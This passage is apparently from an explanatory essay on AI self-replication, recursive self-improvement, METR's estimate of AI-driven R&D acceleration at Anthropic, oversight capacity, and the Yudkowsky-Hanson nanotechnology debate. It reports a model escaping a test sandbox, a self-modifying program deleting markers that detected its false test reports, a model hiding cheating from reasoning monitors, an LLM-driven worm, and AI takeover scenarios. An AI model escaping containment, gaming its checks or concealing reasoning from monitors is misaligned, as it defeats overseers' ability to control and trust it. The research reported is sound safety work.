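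Anthropic expected the number of infected devices to double every few days. If that meant every three days, Slammer doubled about 30,000 times as fast. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions that Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked machines, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. If all of them were like the television boxes, they could hold 120,000 copies of the model. Starting from one copy on 15 boxes and doubling every three days, the model would fill them in about seven weeks. People would have much longer to respond than they had with Slammer, though Anthropic thought the copies would be hard to eliminate because there would be no central place to switch them off.

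### Unauthorized access is not replication

In 2026, AI agents also escaped test environments and got into outside systems without replicating themselves. Anthropic said that a preview version of its model Claude Mythos had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and sent a message to a researcher's phone. In Futurism's account, the model did not copy its weights anywhere.

An agent has replicated only if it has caused another working copy of itself to run. Breaking into a system or leaving a different program there is not replication. If a company starts a thousand copies of an agent, the agent has not replicated, because the company made the copies.

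There appears to be no confirmed case of an AI model copying itself outside an experiment. O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a model running on the infected machines. In October, Anthropic still said that self-replication by small models might be months away. There could still be cases that nobody has noticed or reported.

### How intelligence changes replication

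Ordinary worms fit Freitas and Merkle's expectation that simple replicators would come before intelligent ones. Slammer needed no AI and spread two decades before capable language models existed. With language models, however, developers built the intelligence first, for other purposes, and the ability to replicate is emerging from it.

Hintze offers some direct evidence that more capable models are better at making replicators. He asked models to write a program that trains a tiny language model, which must then produce a working program for training the next one. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized ones. None of the 18 models he ran on local hardware succeeded, though they had at most 30 billion parameters and he had compressed them to save memory.

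Intelligence can also let a replicator reach more machines. The worm WannaCry, which disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single flaw, as Slammer did. Fixing that flaw stops such a worm. Cleverhans, a research group at the University of Toronto, built a prototype worm that uses a language model to look for different weaknesses as it spreads. It travelled through an isolated network of Linux, Windows and household devices, and fixing any one flaw would not have stopped it.

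In the logistic equation, this kind of intelligence raises the ceiling K because more machines become possible targets. A large model lowers the growth rate R because each copy takes longer to send and set up, and it offsets some of the gain in K because fewer machines can run it. A smaller model can run on more machines but may not be capable enough to copy itself to them, as in Anthropic's tests.

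### Exact copies do not evolve

The Toronto worm can do many more things than Slammer, but those abilities came from the people who trained its model, and copying the weights exactly adds no new ones. Hintze tested whether language models could gain abilities by evolving, using models far smaller than the ones people use.

In one experiment, Hintze evolved populations of 100 models at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Each model had about 10,800 weights and produced a program that copied those weights with small random changes. It also produced a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. The original model handled half the blocks correctly, and the working descendants averaged only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes to the copying program accumulated faster than selection removed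 them.

Twelve populations survived at that rate because they stopped mutating. Nearly all their working members had acquired the same two-character change, which disabled the line of the program that altered the weights, so they made exact copies and stopped evolving. When Hintze prevented exact copies from reproducing, all 80 new populations died out.

Hintze had more success when each model trained its child from a text containing the instructions, and mutations occurred mainly in the game controller. That lineage found a perfect controller in 107 steps. In another lineage, he rewarded copying that was accurate and used little computation. The computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the network lost the part that relates different pieces of text to each other. Like Spiegelman's RNA, this lineage became simpler when selection rewarded little except copying.

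Training a child is much harder for a model with general knowledge. Hintze trained a new model on the output of Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in practical use. After two billion tokens, or pieces of text, the child could reproduce the copying instructions well, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Making the child took about two days on an advanced processor.

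In Anthropic's October study, small models left notes on what they had learned, so later copies could improve without any change to their weights. Success at one setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This gain was on a single task, and it doesn't show that notes would keep adding new abilities.

Hintze also proposed, but did not test, a model that copies its weights and then trains the copy on material it has inherited and changed. Such a model could choose what its successor learns, so it would not have to depend on useful copying errors.

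## Measurements of AI systems improving AI systems

Hintze imagined a model that trains its own successor. AI companies already use their models to help write and test the software behind the next ones, so people can now measure the feedback that Good only asserted. Whether it amounts to an explosion depends on how the pace of improvement changes as the machines get better. The simplest equation for this is

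dI/dt = k × I^a

where I is the ability of the best AI system, k sets the starting pace, and a measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement.

### Three kinds of growth

Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, k × I^(a−1). If a is below 1, this rate falls as ability rises. If a is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, which is exponential growth. If a is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and ability becomes infinite at time I₀^(1−a) / (k(a−1)), where I₀ is the starting ability. In this table ability starts at 1, and k is 1 per year:

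| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.8 | 6.8 | 576 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,000 | no solution |

With a = 0.5, ability still grows 36-fold in ten years, but its percentage growth rate falls to a sixth of its starting value. No real machine can become infinitely able, so in the last column something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to lower a before the two years were up. A value just above 1 wouldn't produce a sudden explosion, since at a = 1.01 ability would take a century to reach infinity.

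In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) split a into two parts and apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of given ability takes less computing power to train. The first part is the effect of past discoveries on new ones when the researchers stay the same. Past discoveries provide tools but also use up the easy ideas, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this part is well below 1. The second part is the help that better AI gives to research. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent. If better AI adds another 0.3 per cent, a is 0.7 and growth slows. If it adds 0.8 per cent, a is 1.2 and growth speeds up even with no extra staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

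Ability has no natural unit, so its percentage growth depends on the scale chosen. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, measures ability in points. Cunningham and colleagues define ability as e raised to the index, so a steady rise in points counts as exponential growth. On the index itself, the same rise is linear. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't depend on which scale is used.

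### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the unknown quantity the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give an average of 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not intend the example as evidence about AI, but it shows why the speed of each cycle matters as much as the return. An AI that can rewrite its own software has a faster cycle than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

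His evidence for high returns comes partly from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve. He also argued that civilization has grown through agriculture, science and computers even though no one could enlarge or speed up a human brain. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so its growth should be much steeper than ours.

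Yudkowsky himself called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Years of natural selection are a poor measure of engineering effort, and larger brains evolved without anyone having to pay for a data centre. The number of people looking for new ideas also rose greatly over the history of civilization, so that history doesn't show what a fixed group of researchers would have achieved by using their discoveries to make further ones.

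Yudkowsky also considered the opposing case, in which performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. If an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself, it gains 13.8 units, the natural logarithm of a million. When it reinvests these, the total return rises from 13.81551 to 13.81552, and the process has effectively stopped. He replies that the evolutionary record shows no such steep rise in the work needed for further gains. That is a reasonable argument against logarithmic returns, but *a* could be well above the logarithmic case and still below 1.

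### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that machines may reach human intelligence but disputes how fast their intelligence would grow afterwards. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible isn't enough. As a warning, he cites von Foerster and colleagues, who in 1960 fitted accelerating growth to the world's population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected instead that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

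Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, and it counts heavily against anyone confident of a thousandfold rise in eighteen months. It counts less against a more modest claim, such as that AI will double or triple the pace of AI research for a few years, because that claim needs only ordinary evidence, and some now exists.

His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but companies needed about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep up that rate.

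The best reply to this objection uses the same chip figures. Chip capacity doubled 21.5 times in 43 years while research effort rose eighteenfold, so effort rose only about 14 per cent per doubling. If each doubling had itself added more than 14 per cent to research effort, chip progress would have accelerated without any extra people. Growth could therefore run away even as ideas get harder to find, if machines do enough of the research. Thorstad could answer that engineers were already designing chips with better and better computers, and their productivity fell anyway. But engineers had to operate those computers, so we can't tell from the record what happens when a computer can do the engineer's job.

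Thorstad also asks what people mean when they claim that machine intelligence has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years. Twenty-five doublings of chip capacity give about that number, but as Harris had conceded, more computing power is not the same as more intelligence.

### Programs that rewrite programs

The strictest version of self-improvement is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this program may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely available for useful software, so later researchers replaced them with tests.

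In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one program that used a language model to fix software. The system repeatedly chose a program from its archive, had it edit its own code, tested the new version on programming problems, and stored that version if it still worked. After 80 rounds, the best program fixed 50 per cent of a set of real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first. On a second set of problems, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Useful changes included better tools for editing files and generating several solutions to compare.

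The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing which program to modify stayed the same throughout. The system learned to make better use of a fixed model, and its score could never exceed 100 per cent. Similarly, programs in Avida gained new functions only while there were rewards left to earn. In one run of the self-modifying system, a program was supposed to stop reporting tests it had never run, but it removed the markers used to detect such reports. A self-modifying system's score is a reliable measure of improvement only if the system can't rewrite the test.

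Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves algorithms by having language models propose changes to a program and scoring them with an automatic test. Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent. The calculation therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

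Cunningham and colleagues describe this effect in general terms. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost almost in half, and improving it further saves little more. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, optimizing it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves whatever is easy to test and further gains then depend on progress elsewhere.

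### How much of the work Claude leads

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI systems can do a growing share of a company's research without each round of improvement making the next one easier. That share is still the easiest thing to measure.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure called the R&D Automation Index. The company said its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90 per cent of the work, and ran none of it entirely alone.

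*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the levels.

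Claude was thus grading Claude, and a systematic error in its judgement could affect every category. If Claude improves slightly at many tasks that it already nearly leads, the share it leads can also rise sharply without a comparable advance in research. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of time saved. If the 26 per cent of tasks that Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of the time, and Claude now did them instantly, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the part of a process that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole (Amdahl's law).

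### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has made the most direct attempt to measure the pace of improvement. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They studied unreleased models and records of computing and staff numbers, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

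METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that the company had made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one. The estimate varies a good deal with the data and the method:

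| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | about 12 |

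Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the trend has been steady apart from one jump. The new internal models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders can't test them.

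The productivity figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered it very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already written that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

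METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

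That is close to Anthropic's own estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

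Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. The finding also covers only one company for one year, and mostly concerns tasks whose answers a computer can verify. METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal.

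Despite these doubts, the assessment is better evidence than anything the writers of 2000 had. It makes a moderate speed-up due to AI likely, but it doesn't show AI working alone. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

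A doubled pace does not prove that a is above 1, because much weaker feedback could produce it. Suppose each improvement leads, through better AI researchers, to a further improvement G times as large. The total is 1 + G + G² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − G) if G is below 1. At G = 0.5, the total is 2, so if companies keep adding people and chips at their usual rate, feedback half as strong as an explosion requires can double the pace permanently. This is the same series as in the earlier example, where each machine gains half as much ability as the one before. At G = 0.9, the pace is ten times as fast, and at G = 1, the total grows without limit.

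Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback in September 2026, before METR published its assessment. Cunningham himself works at METR. They multiplied three quantities:

1. The return on research, meaning the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Each roughly triples every year, so this is about 1.
2. The rise in ability when efficiency increases. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5, with ability defined as above.
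3. The rise in research effort when AI ability increases by one point on the Epoch index.

For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product must be greater than 1, so the third quantity must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

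Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent (ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087). That falls short of 15 per cent, and they thought the fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate.

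Dividing 0.087 by the threshold of 0.154 gives G = 0.56, which implies a long-run pace 2.3 times as fast as without help from AI. METR's estimate of about 2 is roughly what this model predicts for feedback that is strong but can't sustain itself. Both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement may be partly luck, but METR's finding and the September calculation don't contradict each other.

The average over those 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising. According to polls in METR's assessment, productivity doubled in a few months, from about 6 times to about 12, when staff moved from Mythos 5 to the best internal model. If that were accurate, it would meet the 15 per cent threshold as long as the newer model is less than 4.5 points ahead. Anthropic has not published the difference, and METR dismisses the polls, so they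 can't establish whether the threshold was met. The calculation is worth repeating when better data appear.

The inputs could also run short. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and some new algorithms work only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In an extreme case, AI systems stop improving soon after companies stop adding computing power, however good the algorithms get. High-quality data might run out. Local opposition had blocked at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026. METR, however, found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment, and said it was not confident in this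 conclusion.

AI could get better at AI research at an ever-increasing rate while its usefulness in a hospital or on a building site rose slowly. Improving AI research requires skill at programming and at problems with a clear score. Cunningham and colleagues call these skills narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter in messier work. Their equation for self-sustaining acceleration includes only narrow capabilities. However, narrow progress might produce an algorithm that learns new work quickly, and broad capabilities would then catch up.

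### Whether people can still follow the work

Greater ability doesn't necessarily require greater complexity. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. That gain doesn't require the training software to be 700 times as complicated. People also couldn't interpret a model's billions of learned numbers before AI began helping with the research, so self-improvement didn't cause that gap in understanding.

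However, the amount of software that people are supposed to check has grown quickly. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that each researcher's output has more than doubled if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagreed. If the code is just wordier, research output and functional complexity have grown much less than the line count.

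The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the slowest step at Anthropic, and The Decoder describes the same bottleneck. This fits the runaway argument's claim that control grows more slowly than the thing it controls. But the reviewers lack time, and one who has eight times as much to read may understand every line and still fall behind. Anthropic could slow down, hire more reviewers or let AI do the reviewing. Of these, only the last makes people dependent on machines they haven't checked.

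AI already does most of the monitoring of AI agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors examined over a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. The system can work well if the monitors rank the records correctly, but people see too few records to notice a kind of problem that the monitors consistently miss.

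Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it, but it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

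Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less useful for detecting misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and often said so in its reasoning. When they trained it with a penalty for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They recommended leaving the reasoning alone during training, even if the model performed somewhat worse, so that people could still learn from reading it.

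## Whether advanced AI would bring self-replicating nanotechnology, or the reverse

The runaway argument needs self-replicating nanotechnology and self-improving AI to speed each other up. Harris expected whichever came first to bring the other almost immediately. That prediction contains two claims, that AI would bring the nanotechnology and that the nanotechnology would bring AI, and they have fared differently. AI now speeds up AI research, and it reached that point on chips from ordinary factories, without any self-replicating machines.

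### From cheap hardware to intelligence

If replicators made computing power extremely cheap, a programmer might not need to understand intelligence to build an AI. The computer could try vast numbers of programs and keep the ones that performed best. In late 2008, Yudkowsky thought that somebody would "brute-force" a dangerous AI in roughly this way on nanocomputers, and that the end of the world would follow shortly. He was debating the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog at the time, and their posts were later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

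In the same debate, he explained why hardware alone is not enough. He said he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to write human knowledge into a computer by hand, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. With a poor algorithm, thousands of times more computing power might bring only a small gain. He also discussed Moravec's 1988 forecast of computing power in 2008, which was about right. Moravec had expected the supercomputers of 2008 to match the human brain in raw power, but they did nothing resembling human thought.

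Capable language models came more than a decade later, after researchers had found better ways to train neural networks and could buy far more computing power. The idea that cheap hardware leads to intelligence was therefore partly right, because the new methods needed an enormous amount of hardware. But the electronics industry supplied it, as Joy had expected.

In a 1999 essay that he reposted during the debate, Hanson argued that a self-contained molecular factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, and that this would take artificial intelligence far beyond anything that existed. If he was right, advanced AI would have to come before this kind of nanotechnology and could not result from it.

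Replicating factories might still help AI by making more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: improving software, designing better chips and producing more chips. Better software can run on existing chips straight away, but a better chip design needs a factory, and more production usually needs new factories. Self-replication would mainly speed up factory construction.

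It is unclear how much AI progress now depends on the supply of chips, though METR, as described earlier, saw no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic over the following year. The benefit of replicating factories would also depend on their speed. Doubling the stock of chips once a year might be only a modest gain over building ordinary factories, but doubling it every month would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. Chips are among the hardest things for a replicator to make, so a machine that can make only some of its own parts, like the RepRap printer, would not help much.

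### The 2008 exchange on nanotechnology

Yudkowsky worried that nanotechnology could free its owner from suppliers. A company that writes better software still has to buy chips and electricity, but a molecular factory that makes its own parts and solar cells would not have to buy either. Each improvement could then lead to the next without delays from the rest of the economy. Because atoms of the same kind are identical, he thought of the factory's surroundings as an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts.

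Yudkowsky did not think replicators alone would let anyone take over the world. If a hundred groups were racing to build them and one succeeded a week before the others, its machines might spread across the planet in days. But the group would still need weapons or surveillance systems to rule it, and somebody would have to design those and make them work. Machines can also be partly self-replicating. By the time one country's machines could make all their own parts, other countries' machines might make most of theirs, and everyone would still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, mainly because engineering is hard even when manufacturing is easy. The only assumption he objected to in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* was that broken parts always fail visibly, immediately and without side effects.

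Machine minds could remove this limit by doing the engineering. Yudkowsky imagined a world that already has nanotechnology and is racing to run copies of human minds on computers. One group gets its copied researchers running a day before the others. If they think 10,000 times as fast as people, they do more than a year's work in an hour. If they use that hour to make themselves ten times faster, they do more than ten years' work in the next. He didn't believe in this particular future, but used it to argue that a small lead becomes much more dangerous once a group controls both its manufacturing and its research.

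Hanson thought this picture greatly underestimated how much people depend on one another. He called the mistake a dream of autarky, or self-sufficiency, and compared it to planning independent space colonies when nobody was settling Antarctica or the sea floor. Small isolated groups become more capable, but groups that trade remain far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. Their ideas were excellent, but the team lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

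He also saw no reason for molecular manufacturing to be local. The output of a plant that processes bulk materials rises roughly with its volume, while its cost rises with its surface area. A plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Yudkowsky replied that computers usually use their own general-purpose processors, even though sending data to specialized machines elsewhere costs very little. He agreed that automation would probably increase step by step.

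Hanson pointed out that an AI will find it harder to build what it needs in secret if production stays spread out. Yudkowsky answered that a clever AI could order proteins by mail without raising any alarm. When Hanson said it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world, Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can already replicate. Hanson said he was only drawing attention to how much intelligence this assumed. A week-old program would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

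They also disagreed about whether the winner would take everything. Hanson warned that people can bring about a total war over any technology by expecting one. Yudkowsky thought this could be true of nanotechnology, where one group would pull ahead only if the others did not share their progress. He considered AI less manageable because he expected jumps so large that the leader could take over even after sharing everything up to that point.

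Later events have supported Hanson and Yudkowsky on different points. Hanson predicted in his essay that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone built a single module that could pass for a person in conversation. General-purpose language models have made that prediction look wrong. But the companies that build them still depend on chipmakers and power companies, as Hanson would have expected. Neither AI nor nanotechnology has yet given one group the kind of lead Yudkowsky feared.

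### What intelligence cannot remove

A materials scientist raised a different objection in a 2013 essay, *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"). The writer found superhuman AI plausible but doubted that only a lack of intelligence prevents people from making an assembler from a few bottles of chemicals. Moving a bonded atom takes energy, no matter how intelligent the person moving it is. The writer compared the task to building any desired Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded.

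The Schrödinger equation, which governs chemistry, also becomes extremely hard to solve as particles are added. An exact description of n interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Doubling a computer's memory makes room for only one more particle. An AI would therefore have to rely on approximations and check them by experiment, as chemists do.

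The comparison with Lego fits chemistry in a flask better than mechanosynthesis, because the operators of the atom-placing microscope described earlier can see where they are working. Their success rates are still far too low for an assembler, but that is a problem of reliability and speed, which a better designer might reduce.

Machine learning has also made some of the hard calculations unnecessary. The 2013 essay listed "cracks protein folding" among the phrases that made its writer uneasy. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It was trained on more than 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. AlphaFold could skip much of the physics only because people had already done the experiments. Designers of diamond-like assemblers have no comparable collection of results.

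In the discussion below the essay, a biologist argued that life shows what molecular machines can do. Organisms join a few dozen standard building blocks into chains and tolerate many errors. The biologist estimated that about 10 per cent of the large proteins in a human body have a wrong amino acid somewhere. Another reader objected that birds would have been a poor guide to jet aircraft. The biologist replied that jets depend on concentrated fuel and a large industry, and that artificial molecular systems might likewise outperform life by using electricity and parts made elsewhere. Such systems could be very useful, but they would have low closure and could not spread on their own like gray goo.

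Amdahl's law applies here too, because experiments take time however fast an AI thinks. The AI could choose more informative experiments, and an automated laboratory could run many of them at once, day and night. But neither would shorten a reaction that takes a week, and any experiment that depends on its result would have to wait.

### Viruses that an AI designed

The best evidence that AI can design something that replicates comes from biology. Evo is a language model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. In bacteria, genes with related functions often sit next to each other. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (2025) describes how researchers used this pattern to generate new genes with a chosen kind of function using Evo, and some of the genes worked.

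A team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute then used two versions of Evo to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. They released their results in September 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues). According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they selected nearly 300 designs from thousands of candidates and built 285. Sixteen of these, or 5.6 per cent, produced viruses that multiplied and killed bacteria.

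Some of the new viruses beat the natural one in direct competition, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. CAS, a chemistry information service, notes that a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not kill these bacteria. One design included a packaging protein only distantly related to the natural virus's own. The AI therefore produced some new abilities, as well as copies with minor changes.

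But the researchers had given the model a lot of help by using a natural virus, ΦX174, as a template. Its genome, the first DNA genome ever sequenced (in 1977), is only about 5,400 bases long, less than a hundredth of the length of the *Mycoplasma genitalium* genome. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the experiment to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a poem about a sailor who kills an albatross. The comparison is a little harsh, since a mere copy of ΦX174 would not have overcome resistant bacteria, but it is right that the model did not have to invent a virus from nothing.

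Like all viruses, the new ones need a living host, in this case *E. coli*. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) argues that the hard part is now making sure that everything in the genome works together in its host, rather than writing plausible DNA. The less a design resembles known genomes, the less people can predict by comparing it with them, and the more laboratory testing it needs.

Longer genomes will make this harder. CAS reports that as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. As a rough illustration, suppose every stretch of 5,400 bases independently has a 5.6 per cent chance of working. A genome ten times as long would then work about once in 3 trillion attempts. Better models should improve these odds, but bacterial genomes are even longer.

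The result makes Yudkowsky's mail-order route seem less fanciful than it did in 2008, at least for designing biological replicators. In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material. The experiment is much weaker evidence about assemblers, which have no natural template and no living host to build them.

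### Robots that build robots

AI could also bring about self-replicating industry without nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, examine what would happen if AI could do all the thinking that production requires. Writing for the research organization Forethought, they expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. By bringing average workers closer to the best and drawing more people into manual jobs, it might raise physical output about tenfold.
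2. Robots take over the manual work, including the work of building more robots. With present physical technology, their number might double about once a year.
3. Machines become smaller and faster until industry reaches nanotechnology.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, so growth would be much faster even at the start of the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar then expect growth to accelerate, because robots become cheaper to build as people gain experience making them. They estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

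That range makes an enormous difference. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time then halves after every one, three or five doublings, until it is less than a week:

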